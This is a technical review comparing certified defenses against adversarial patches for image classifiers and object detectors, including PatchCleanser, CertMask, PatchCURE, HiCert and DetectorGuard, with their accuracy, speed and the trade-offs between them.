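Guarding against a larger patch requires larger masks but not more of them. With 36 masks, certified accuracy falls from 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy is still above 80% at that size. When Xiang and colleagues designed the masks for four times the real patch area, clean accuracy barely changed, though certified accuracy fell.

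The shape of the patch matters more for compute. A long, thin patch may not fit inside a square mask even if its area is small. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues used masks built around six shapes, from 5×224 to 224×5 pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch of the same area. Clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with square masks alone, possibly because the model must predict a wrong label under more second masks before the defense accepts it, but with only 500 images the difference could also be chance.

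Defending against a second patch takes many more passes, because the masks must be applied in pairs so that at least one pair hides both patches. A 6×6 grid gives 630 pairs of different masks, so even an easy image would take 630 passes, or 3.3 seconds at ViT-B's speed. On the same 500 images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

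These averages combine classes with very different results. PatchCleanser certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those of the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. Small objects are generally harder to certify because a mask can cover them completely. The Appenzeller may instead be difficult because it resembles several other breeds and a mask can hide the markings that tell them apart.

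### When a mask hides the symbol on a traffic sign

Traffic signs are an extreme case of this problem because speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 GTSRB images in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026). They resized the signs to 128×128 pixels for ResNet-50 and allowed a 20×20 patch, covering 2.4% of the image. The 36 masks were 38 pixels wide.

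With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the images. Tests on a small convolutional network show why. A single mask at the edge of the sign led to an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. Certification requires all 666 predictions to be correct, so an error under one central mask prevents it. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

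Saxena and colleagues' solution is mask-aware training. They cover each training image with two masks from PatchCleanser's grid and train the network to give the correct label. Half the time, they draw one of the masks from the central 4×4 part of the grid, so the network learns to use whatever remains visible around the symbol. The procedure for classifying and certifying images stays the same, so the proof still holds and the number of masks doesn't change.

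| | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, mask-aware | Small network, normal training | Small network, mask-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defense | 99.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Certified robust accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% | 1.7% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy with patches, no defense | 76.6% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy with patches, PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% | 72.8% | 80.9% |

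For ResNet-50, mask-aware training raises certified accuracy by 55.2 points and lowers defended clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Replacing an undefended, normally trained network with this defended one lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points, from 99.2% to 93.7%, and raises the share of misread signs almost eightfold, from 0.8% to 6.3%. On ImageNet, where the undefended network already makes many errors, PatchCleanser increases errors by less than a tenth.

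On these signs, PatchCleanser without mask-aware training lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points and made ResNet-50 slightly less accurate on patched images than it was with no defense.

An adaptive attack might push accuracy below the 85.7% measured with patches, because Saxena and colleagues optimised the patches digitally against the undefended network, at random positions. It could not push accuracy on these images below the certified 60.0%. They also trained each network only once, so the 0.6-point loss for the small network is too small to interpret.

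The improvement from 4.8% to 60.0% probably overstates the advantage of mask-aware training over PatchCleanser, because Saxena and colleagues did not include Cutout in their comparison. Cutout blacks out random squares in the training images, and PatchCleanser's developers use it by default. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Cutout raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%. A mask can hide the digit in a speed limit as well as in a house number, so Cutout might have achieved much of the same gain on traffic signs.

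Clean accuracy on the house numbers also rose slightly with Cutout, from 96.6% to 96.9%, so training with masks doesn't have to reduce it. Saxena and colleagues masked every training image, but their method allows some to be left unmasked, which might recover part of the lost accuracy.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already used masked training images to improve PatchCleanser on ordinary photographs. But no training method can restore digits that two masks hide completely, so some signs may remain impossible to certify with masks of this size.

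### Certifying a live frame

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean test images with known labels, but an operator might also want to know whether the label for the current frame is trustworthy. The operator could replace the correct label in the certification test with the classifier's own prediction for the frame, but this never certifies a successfully attacked frame. The mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the prediction for the unmasked frame, so the predictions can't all agree.

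*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by applying up to four masks at once. On ImageNet with a 16-pixel patch, it reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images. The method assumes that each frame is either clean or contains one patch of at most the stated size.

With PatchCleanser's default grid, labeling an easy clean frame would require a model pass for each of the 666 combinations of up to two masks. Certifying it would require 7,806 passes to cover all combinations of up to three, which would take about 41 seconds at ViT-B's throughput. An attacked frame also requires copies with four masks, bringing the total to as many as 66,711 distinct combinations. A smaller grid would reduce these numbers sharply, but for now this kind of certificate suits stored images better than live video.

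### CertMask's single round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim in *CertMask*, presented at AAAI, that their defense gives a stronger guarantee than PatchCleanser with less computation. They report 84.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. The undefended ViT has 84.8% clean accuracy, so the reported drop is 0.3 points. PatchCleanser's original figures with the same type of network are 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy.

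CertMask uses only one round of masks, but arranges them so that several hide each possible patch position. In the main experiments this number, k, is six, from threefold coverage horizontally and twofold coverage vertically. CertMask then applies a voting rule:

1. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the majority label.

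Lyu and colleagues describe the work as growing in proportion to the number of masks n, compared with n² for PatchCleanser. This comparison is misleading because the two defenses use very different numbers of masks. CertMask's own formula for an image of width L, masks of width M, a patch of width p and a×b coverage is

number of masks = ⌈aL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL / (M − p)⌉.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, L is 224, M is 48 and p is 32. With 3×2 coverage, the formula gives ⌈672/16⌉ × ⌈448/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. CertMask therefore needs 1,176 passes for every image, even when all the predictions agree. This is 33 times PatchCleanser's minimum, 17 times its average on clean images and nearly twice its worst case of 666. At ViT-B's throughput on the A4000, CertMask would take about 6 seconds per image.

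So many masks are needed because each is only 16 pixels wider than the patch and covers few positions. The formula also allows for patches centred at the edge of the image. Leaving out patches that extend past the edge would reduce the total to roughly 860, still far more than PatchCleanser needs. Challenger masking already had a worst case that grows in proportion to n, with at most 71 passes for the default grid.

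Neither the conference paper nor the extended version, also titled *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports a run time or throughput. The extended version lists only the hardware, a server with eight RTX A6000 GPUs. It is also inconsistent about how k affects the amount of computation. The main text attributes a result to fewer masks at higher k, but the formula and the appendix both imply that a higher k means more computation.

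Replicated tiling, an alternative arrangement, places k identical copies of each mask in the same position. The copies add no information because the classifier always produces the same output for the same image. Lyu and colleagues' results for a 3% patch are consistent with this: clean accuracy is 82.0% and certified accuracy is 78.6% with either six copies or single coverage. Running each distinct mask only once takes 196 passes, or about one second per image.

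### CertMask's voting rule can fail

The appendix to the extended version proves four geometric theorems: when a mask covers a patch, how many masks a one-dimensional image needs, a lower bound for k-fold coverage in two dimensions, and how close replicated tiling comes to that bound. None proves that the voting rule returns the correct label, so the following check of the rule is this reference's own analysis.

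Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch that exactly six masks hide. The predictions under those six masks stay correct. A certificate must assume the attacker can control each of the other 1,170 predictions independently, unless there is a proof that the classifier prevents this. CertMask's proofs do not establish any property of the classifier.

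| Votes for the correct label | Votes for one wrong label | Label returned | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,170 | correct | appears exactly six times |
| 7 | 1,169 | wrong | no label appears exactly six times, so the majority wins |
| 1,170 | 6 | wrong | appears exactly six times |

In the second row, the attacker wins by leaving one extra prediction correct, which could easily happen by accident. Neighbouring masks are only about 5 pixels apart horizontally and 8 vertically, so some of them hide nearly all of the patch. The thin strip left visible will often be too small to fool the classifier, which raises the number of correct votes above six.

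This can happen even when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every combination of masks. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "dog" under any of them, but switch to "cat" whenever at least half of a certain printed pattern is visible. With the pattern in the picture, the six masks that cover it give "dog", and so do the nearby masks that hide more than half of it. "Dog" gets more than six votes but at most 54, and "cat" gets over 1,100. CertMask therefore returns "cat", while PatchCleanser returns "dog" because that label passes the two-mask test once a mask hides the pattern.

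Changing the vote count from "exactly six" to "at least six" wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose no single mask covers both patch positions A and B. One photograph shows a dog and has a patch at A that makes the classifier predict "cat" whenever the patch is visible. Another shows a cat and has a patch at B that makes the classifier predict "dog" only under the masks that cover A. Both photographs then produce the same predictions, "dog" under the masks that cover A and "cat" under all the others. Since their correct labels differ, any rule that relies on one-mask predictions alone must get one photograph wrong.

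PatchCleanser distinguishes the two photographs in its second round, when it adds a second mask. In the photograph of the dog, the mask over A already hides the patch, so the prediction stays "dog" wherever the second mask goes. In the photograph of the cat, adding a mask over B hides the patch and changes the prediction to "cat", so "dog" fails the test.

One round of masks can still support a weaker guarantee. If the classifier is right under every mask on the clean image, then on a patched version the predictions either all agree on the correct label or disagree, which signals a possible attack. Minority Reports, which gives only this weaker guarantee, certifies 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. CertMask's 75.5% is so close that it may measure the same guarantee. Lyu and colleagues do not spell out their certification test, and without a proof for the voting rule, the 75.5%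 should not be ranked against PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

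## Can a classifier with a guarantee run as fast as one without?

PatchCleanser is slow because it masks the image, so every masked copy needs its own forward pass. A defense could avoid most of this work by running the network once and masking the features it produces. This fails in an ordinary network because each late feature depends on the whole image, so a patch can corrupt all of them. Several certified defenses therefore limit how much of the image each feature depends on. One of them classifies almost as many images per second as an undefended ViT-B, but its clean accuracy is 5.4 points lower.

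The earliest certified patch defense added no time to a prediction. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) first showed the value of a guarantee by testing LGS, which has none. With a patch covering 2% of the image, LGS kept 78% accuracy when the attacker ignored the defense, but 14% when the attacker computed gradients through the smoothing. They then trained a network whose answers they could check by interval arithmetic. The check allows each pixel under the patch any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no patch at that position can change the label.

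The check needs one interval pass for each patch position, or 193 × 193 = 37,249 passes for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image. A deployed camera can skip the check and run the network once. The method lowers accuracy, because the ranges widen from layer to layer and the network has to learn to keep them narrow. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, put its clean accuracy below 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in only ten classes. Xiang and colleagues left the method out of their ImageNet comparison because it takes too much computation at that scale.

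### How many features can a patch corrupt?

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. In a network of 3×3 convolutions that move one pixel at a time, a feature in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels and a feature in the second on 5×5. After dozens of layers the receptive field can span the image. In a vision transformer, it can span the image after a single layer, because attention relates every square of the image to all the others.

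Suppose a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields start s pixels apart. In each direction, the patch can corrupt at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features. A receptive field overlaps the patch if its left edge lies anywhere between r − 1 pixels to the left of the patch and the patch's last pixel. That range contains p + r − 1 positions, and a receptive field starts at only one in every s of them.

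For example, Xiang and colleagues built ViT14x1, a variant of ViT-B that applies attention only among the 14 squares in each strip of the image. Each strip is 16 pixels wide and spans the image in the other direction, so r and s are both 16. A 32-pixel patch can therefore corrupt at most ⌈47/16⌉ = 3 of the 14 strips, whatever the attacker prints on it, and at least 11 are unaffected. In the ordinary ViT-B, r is 224, so the formula gives a limit of 16 strips. Because the image has only 14, this limit guarantees nothing.

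The shares in the table come from the same formula. The accuracies and speeds are for the undefended networks, run on the A4000 graphics card.

| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Features a 32-pixel patch can corrupt | Clean accuracy | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 224×224 | all | 83.7% | 191.7 images/s |
| ViT14x2 | 224×32 | 2 of 7 strips (29%) | 79.4% | 195.2 images/s |
| ViT14x1 | 224×16 | 3 of 14 strips (21%) | 77.4% | 190.4 images/s |
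| ViT2x2 | 32×32 | 4 of 49 blocks (8%) | 72.7% | 166.7 images/s |

Clean accuracy falls as the receptive field shrinks because the network can no longer relate distant parts of the object. One 32-pixel block might show fur and another an ear, but no feature combines them, and the classifier can only add up the evidence from each block at the end. This loss occurs before any defense logic runs and makes up most of the total accuracy loss in the fast defenses.

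Speed hardly changes for the strip-based networks. ViT14x2 compares 2,646 pairs of squares per layer instead of 19,110, but rearranging the squares into groups takes up most of the time saved. Convolutional networks lose more speed. BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 with smaller kernels and strides, processes 184 to 192 images per second, while ResNet-50 processes 295.5. BagNet is slower because its smaller strides leave larger feature maps to process. Its clean accuracy is 67.3% with a 17-pixel receptive field and 74.7% with a 45-pixel one, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50.

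### One pass and a vote

Three defenses from 2020 and 2021, Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert, run a network with small receptive fields once and add up the class scores from all the regions. One corrupted region could still produce a score large enough to outweigh the rest. To prevent this, Clipped BagNet caps the scores, PatchGuard masks the scores of suspicious regions, and BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura, rounds every score to 0 or 1.

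Rounding turns the scores into votes, so certification only requires counting. Suppose 100 regions vote, a patch can corrupt any block of nine, and the correct class leads a rival by 55 votes to 40. Each corrupted region can take a vote from the correct class and give one to the rival, so nine can reduce the lead by 18. A simple test therefore requires a lead of more than 18 votes, and this image fails because its lead is only 15.

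BagCert's test also uses the location of the votes. For each possible block, it sets aside the nine votes inside and checks whether the correct class leads by more than nine among the other 91. If the lead inside every block is at most five votes, the lead outside is at least ten, and the image passes against this rival. Metzen and Yatsura found that their test typically certifies about 3 percentage points more images than the simple one. Running totals, like those in SAC, make checking every block fast.

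On CIFAR-10, BagCert ran certification on all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one GPU, or 4.3 ms per image. It reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5-pixel patches, which cover 2.4% of the image. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is far harder for all three defenses.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 images/s |
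| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 images/s |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 images/s |

All three run at more than 90% of the speed of ViT-B, but ResNet-50, the network they modify, is about 1.6 times as fast as they are. The differences in speed among the three are too small to matter, since a second table in the same paper lists PatchGuard at 162.9 images per second. Replacing ResNet-50 with PatchGuard would reduce accuracy on clean images by 25.5 percentage points.

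Better networks and training recover much of this loss. When Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard with a newly trained BagNet that has a 33-pixel receptive field, clean accuracy rose to 67.2%, and with ViT14x2 it reached 76.9% at 193.4 images per second. Certified accuracy did not improve, at 24.0% with the BagNet and 23.1% with ViT14x2. The low clean accuracies of 2020 and 2021 therefore came more from the networks of the time than from small receptive fields, while the weak guarantee comes from the way PatchGuard combines the features.

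### Many cropped views

De-randomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, limits the receptive field without changing the network. It blanks out everything except a narrow column of the image, classifies what is left, repeats this with the column at every position, and returns the most common label. The bound above still applies, with a spacing of one pixel. If the column is 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can affect 50 of 224 votes, so a lead of more than 100 votes guarantees the label.

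Each vote takes a forward pass, and de-randomized smoothing runs one pass per column of the image. Xiang and colleagues estimate that with ResNet-50 it needs 920.9 billion arithmetic operations per image, about 224 times the 4.1 billion for a single ResNet-50 pass. Classifying one image takes about 2.5 seconds. Clean accuracy is only 44.4%, because a narrow column often shows too little of the object.

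Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP, all from 2022, replace ResNet-50 with vision transformers, which handle missing parts of the image better. A transformer can also skip the blank squares, as Smoothed ViT does, so each pass takes less compute.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 images/s |
| Smoothed ViT, robust setting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 images/s |
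| Smoothed ViT, efficient setting | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 images/s |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 images/s |
| ViP, robust setting | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 images/s |
| ViP, efficient setting | 75.3% | 38.3% | 7.7 images/s |

Much of this work is redundant in ViP. Its robust setting uses as much arithmetic as 224 passes of ViT-B and its efficient setting as much as 23, which is consistent with moving the column ten pixels at a time instead of one. Dropping nine tenths of the views lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points and certified accuracy by 2.1. But 23 passes per image still make it much slower than an undefended classifier.

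### Masking halfway through the network

PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, combines the small receptive fields of PatchGuard with the double masking of PatchCleanser. It splits ViT-B, which has 12 attention layers, after layer k. The first k layers use attention within strips or blocks, and they run only once per image because the masks cover features instead of pixels. The remaining 12 − k layers use ordinary attention across the whole image and run again for each mask.

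ViT14x2 divides the image into seven strips, and a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most two neighbouring ones. Six masks, each covering two neighbouring strips, are therefore enough to guarantee that one removes every corrupted feature. The rest of the proof is the same as PatchCleanser's, with the later layers in place of the whole classifier.

Xiang and colleagues start from a pretrained ViT-B and mask random parts of the feature map after layer k during training, so that the later layers learn to work without them. The defended network has no more parameters than the original.

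The choice of k sets the balance between speed and accuracy. If k is 0, PatchCURE repeats the whole network for each mask, as PatchCleanser does. If k is 12, it repeats only an averaging step and one linear layer, which take a tiny fraction of the time. The table gives the results with ViT14x2 on ImageNet.

| Layers run once (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Measured throughput | Predicted throughput | Latency for one image |
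|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 images/s | 191.7 images/s | 10.3 ms |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 images/s | 111.0 images/s | 13.8 ms |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 images/s | 78.1 images/s | 16.5 ms |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 images/s | 60.2 images/s | 21.1 ms |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 images/s | 35.7 images/s | 32.4 ms |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 images/s | 25.4 images/s | 44.1 ms |
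| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 images/s | – | 54.3 ms |

With k = 12, PatchCURE is clearly better than the earlier fast defenses. It also has higher certified accuracy than every smoothing defense in the previous table. Of those, only ECViT has higher clean accuracy, by 0.3 points, and it runs at about a hundredth of the speed. Double masking accounts for much of the gain in certified accuracy, since PatchGuard certifies only 23.1% with the same network.

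PatchCURE with k = 12 has similar throughput to an undefended ViT-B but higher latency. It takes 10.3 ms to process a single image, 37% longer than the undefended model's 7.5 ms. More than half of the extra 2.8 ms comes from the altered network, which takes 9.2 ms even without masking. With a single camera, the guarantee therefore lengthens the wait for each result, though throughput measured on batches doesn't show this.

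### Predicting the speed from the split

The predicted throughput in the table comes from a simple count of layers. Each layer is about a twelfth of a full pass. If PatchCURE runs the first k layers once and the others N times on average, an image takes

k/12 + N(12 − k)/12 passes.

At k = 0 the formula gives N passes, so N is the ratio of the undefended throughput to the measured one, 191.7/19.7, or about 9.7. For k = 6, it gives 0.5 + 4.87 = 5.37 passes, or 35.7 images per second, and for k = 9, 3.18 passes, or 60.2 images per second. The predictions exceed the measured speeds by at most about 6%, probably because masking and rearranging the features also take time.

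N is larger than six, the number of masks, because images on which the masked predictions disagree need a second round, and because running small pieces of a network is less efficient than running all of it. For k from 3 to 11, the operation counts imply that PatchCURE runs the later layers 7.4 to 8.2 times per image, so second rounds account for about half of the gap between N and six, and inefficiency accounts for the rest.

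The formula also accounts for how much repeating the last few layers slows the classifier. Moving the split from layer 12 to layer 11 repeats only one more layer, but throughput falls by 43% because that layer runs almost ten times. Clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points. Moving from k = 6 to k = 0 also cuts throughput by 43%, but adds only 0.4 points. An operator who can allow about 30 ms per image would do well to stop at k = 6, where clean accuracy is 1.9 points below the undefended ViT-B's.

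A larger network is another way to recover accuracy. With ViT-L, which has 24 layers, and masking only at the end, PatchCURE reaches 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. ViT-B with k = 9 gives almost the same results but uses 516 MB of GPU memory instead of 1,203 MB, so splitting the smaller network earlier is the better choice on a device with little memory.

### Strips, blocks and the strength of the guarantee

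No setting with ViT14x2 certifies more than 47.8% of images, while PatchCleanser certifies 61.1%. Mask shape probably explains most of the gap. A mask over two strips removes 29% of the features, whereas one of PatchCleanser's square masks hides only 8% of the image. Certification requires the correct label under two masks, and two of the strip masks can together remove 57% of the features.

Smaller blocks let PatchCURE use smaller masks, but it then needs more of them. With ViT2x2 and k = 0, it certifies 61.6% at 2.0 images per second, essentially the same performance as PatchCleanser. ViT14x1 with k = 0 certifies 53.8% at 8.3 images per second. PatchCleanser's efficient setting is better on both measures, with 55.1% at 12.5 images per second, so PatchCURE's advantage is at the fast end of the range.

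Larger patches widen the gap between strips and blocks. A 64-pixel patch can corrupt three of the seven strips in ViT14x2, and two masks can then remove six. Once the patch is 66 pixels wide and covers 8.7% of the image, it can corrupt four strips, and two masks can remove all seven. That leaves no features to classify, so PatchCURE can certify almost no images. With ViT2x2, the same patch corrupts at most 16 of the 49 blocks. Consistent with this, ViT14x2 with k = 12 lost certified accuracy fastest of the settings compared in Xiang and colleagues' tests with patches of up to 192 pixels.

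ViT2x2 loses the most clean accuracy of the fast networks, but its guarantee holds up best as patches get larger. With k = 12, its clean accuracy is 71.3%, 7.0 points lower than ViT14x2's, while its certified accuracy against the standard 2% patch is only 2.6 points higher. Choosing it makes sense only for an operator who expects larger patches.

PatchCleanser needs at least 630 passes per image to guard against two patches, but with k = 12 each extra mask adds almost no computation. Against two 32-pixel patches, ViT2x2 reached 72.0% clean and 34.9% certified accuracy at 164.6 images per second, about as fast as against one patch.

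PatchCURE loses less clean accuracy on easier datasets. On CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224×224 pixels, the version with ViT14x2 and k = 12 scored 95.3%, which is 2.8 points below the undefended ViT-B's 98.1%. It still made more than twice as many errors. With k = 6, certified accuracy was 70.3% on CIFAR-10 but 33.8% on the house numbers of SVHN, where a strip can easily cover a whole digit.

### Has anything faster appeared since?

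None of the newer ImageNet methods described here improves on PatchCURE at close to undefended speed. Zhou and colleagues still treated PatchCURE as the state of the art among masking defenses when they tested MRCert in 2026, and they measured its accuracy at 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified against a 32-pixel patch. That certified accuracy is higher than any ViT14x2 setting reaches and close to that of ViT14x1 with k = 0, so they probably ran one of the slower versions of PatchCURE.

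MRCert adds a certificate for live frames in exchange for a weaker ordinary guarantee. In the same test, its clean accuracy was 81.3%, but it certified only 39.5% of clean images. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one RTX 3090, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

Newer smoothing defenses still require many passes through the classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, VOT, a smoothing defense from 2024, reached 71.4% clean accuracy, ten points below PatchCURE, and 41.2% certified accuracy. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) introduces CostCert, which certifies that the correct label stays among the k most likely ones. CostCert still classifies column-shaped views with a vision transformer, so its running time should resemble that of Smoothed ViT.

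### Raising an alert instead of naming the object

A defense with a weaker guarantee can certify more images. Minority Reports, which McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020, classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns the label, and otherwise it raises an alert. On an image it certifies, no attack can produce a wrong label without triggering an alert. But any attack can trigger an alert, and the system then needs a fallback.

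Xiang and colleagues count an alert on a clean image as an error because it leaves the camera without a usable label. This makes clean and certified accuracy equal for Minority Reports, because an image counts towards either only if every masked prediction is correct. The team tested the rule on PatchCURE's features and compared it with other alert-only defenses.

| Alert-only defense | Clean and certified accuracy, 2% patch | Throughput |
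|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, ViT14x2, k = 12 | 64.7% | 196.8 images/s |
| PatchCURE, ViT14x1, k = 12 | 63.5% | 192.3 images/s |
| PatchCURE, ViT2x2, k = 12 | 59.5% | 166.5 images/s |
| PatchGuard++ | 49.8% | 151.1 images/s |
| Minority Reports with ViT-B | 74.3% | 2.5 images/s |
| ViP, alert-only version | 74.6% | 2.5 images/s |

The fastest PatchCURE has 20.5 points more certified accuracy and 13.6 points less clean accuracy than the version that always returns a label. The undefended ViT14x2 labels 79.4% of clean images correctly, so with the defense at least 14.7 of every 100 clean images no longer get a correct label, nearly all because of false alerts. On a camera running at 30 frames per second, the defense would raise more than four false alerts a second if the frames were as varied and difficult as ImageNet photographs.

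The number of false alerts depends on the rule for raising an alert. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, compared three rules with the same network and the same 36 masks. ViP and PatchCensor, a similar defense, raise an alert if any masked prediction differs from the prediction for the whole image. PatchGuard++ ignores a differing prediction unless its confidence exceeds a threshold τ, which prevents many false alerts but lets more attacks through. HiCert, the paper's new method, raises an alert if any masked prediction differs or has a confidence below τ.

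HiCert's stricter rule lets it certify some clean images that the others can't, because an image may get a wrong label under some masks as long as the confidence of each wrong label is below τ. If an attacker places the patch where one of those masks covers it and makes all the other predictions agree with the wrong label, the low confidence of the prediction under that mask still triggers the alert.

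Zhou and colleagues report the same clean accuracy, 82.5%, for all three rules because they score the network's labels and ignore alerts. The last column of the table, calculated from their breakdown, gives the share of clean images that get a correct label and no alert.

| Rule | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | False alerts among correctly labelled clean images | Correct label and no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
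| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 77.9% |
| ViP and PatchCensor | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |

At the same threshold, PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy equals HiCert's share of usable clean labels, and vice versa. HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0%, only half a point below the network's clean accuracy, therefore comes with an alert on almost half of the clean images that the network labels correctly. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image but would be useless, because it would also raise an alert on every image.

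Some of the extra alerts are useful even without an attacker, because they flag images that the network mislabels. It mislabels 17.5% of clean images, and ViP's rule raises no alert on 37.9% of those errors, compared with 6.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.8. Frequent alerts might therefore be acceptable at a checkpoint where a guard can take a second look. For a vehicle that brakes at each alert, PatchGuard++ with τ = 0.5 looks more practical, although it certifies 20.6 points less.

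HiCert took 0.16 seconds per image in the main tests, and Zhou and colleagues report that using fewer, larger masks can reduce this to 0.02 seconds without a large loss in performance. They applied the masks to the image itself. HiCert's rule uses only a label and a confidence for each mask, so it should also work with masks applied to PatchCURE's features, where 36 masks add almost no time.

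## What does a guarantee cost an object detector?

A certified classifier protects one label per image, but a patch can make a detector miss an object, misplace its box, give it the wrong class or report an object that isn't there. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first certified defense for detectors against patch hiding attacks, and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger one. Both certify objects one at a time, and only against hiding attacks. Both lower clean AP by less than 1.5 points in their developers' tests. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the time per frame and certifies few objects, while ObjectSeeker certifies up to five times as many but runs the detector 121 times on every frame.

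### What the guarantee covers

ObjectSeeker measures success by intersection over area (IoA), the share of the object's true box that a predicted box covers. It certifies an object if, whatever the patch shows, the output contains a box of the right class with an IoA above a threshold T. The usual setting is T = 0, so any overlap is enough. DetectorGuard gives a weaker guarantee that either a box of any class overlaps the object or the defense raises an alert.

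A certified class label identifies what is in the picture, but a certified detection may be a box around only a pedestrian's foot, or one as large as the whole image. Detection guarantees also don't limit the number of false boxes. Xiang and colleagues show that a defense could replace every alert with image-sized boxes of all classes, and each certified object would still count as detected under an IoA guarantee.

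Certified recall measures protection as the share of labelled objects that a defense certifies. It rises as the detector reports more objects, so both papers set the confidence threshold to give a clean recall of 80% on Pascal VOC and 60% on COCO.

### DetectorGuard looks for unexplained objects

DetectorGuard checks an ordinary detector against a classifier with small receptive fields:

1. The ordinary detector processes the image and produces its boxes.
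2. BagNet turns a 416×416 image into a 48×48 grid of features. A small classification head labels every 8×8 window of the grid, 1,681 windows in all. DetectorGuard adds up the scores in each cell and marks the cells that probably belong to an object, ignoring its class.
3. Each box from the ordinary detector erases the marks inside it. If the remaining marks form a large cluster, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise it outputs the detector's boxes unchanged.

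BagNet's receptive fields are 33 pixels wide and start eight pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most ⌈64/8⌉ = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304. DetectorGuard replaces negative scores with zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the corrupted scores to zero. Certification sets these scores to zero for every patch position and checks whether a cluster of marks survives inside the object's box. If one survives at every position, an attacker who removes the object from the detector's output triggers an alert.

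This design protects clean accuracy from most of BagNet's mistakes. If BagNet misses an object, DetectorGuard uses the detector's output, and if BagNet confuses two classes, the marks stay the same. Only mistaking background for an object hurts clean accuracy, because it causes a false alert. Xiang and Mittal count every object in such an image as missed. Even so, with YOLOv4, clean AP fell only from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO and from 92.9% to 92.4% on VOC.

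False alerts occurred on 1.6% of clean COCO images and 4.0% of clean VOC images. At 30 frames per second, a 1.6% rate would average about one false alert every two seconds, though the alerts would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike.

The guarantee covers few objects. For a 32-pixel patch far from the object, DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 certified 10.1% of COCO objects and 24.6% of VOC objects. A simulated detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised the COCO figure only to 11.5%, so a better detector would hardly help. BagNet limits the guarantee because it often gives real objects weak scores. Lowering the threshold for marking a cell would certify more objects but cause more false alerts.

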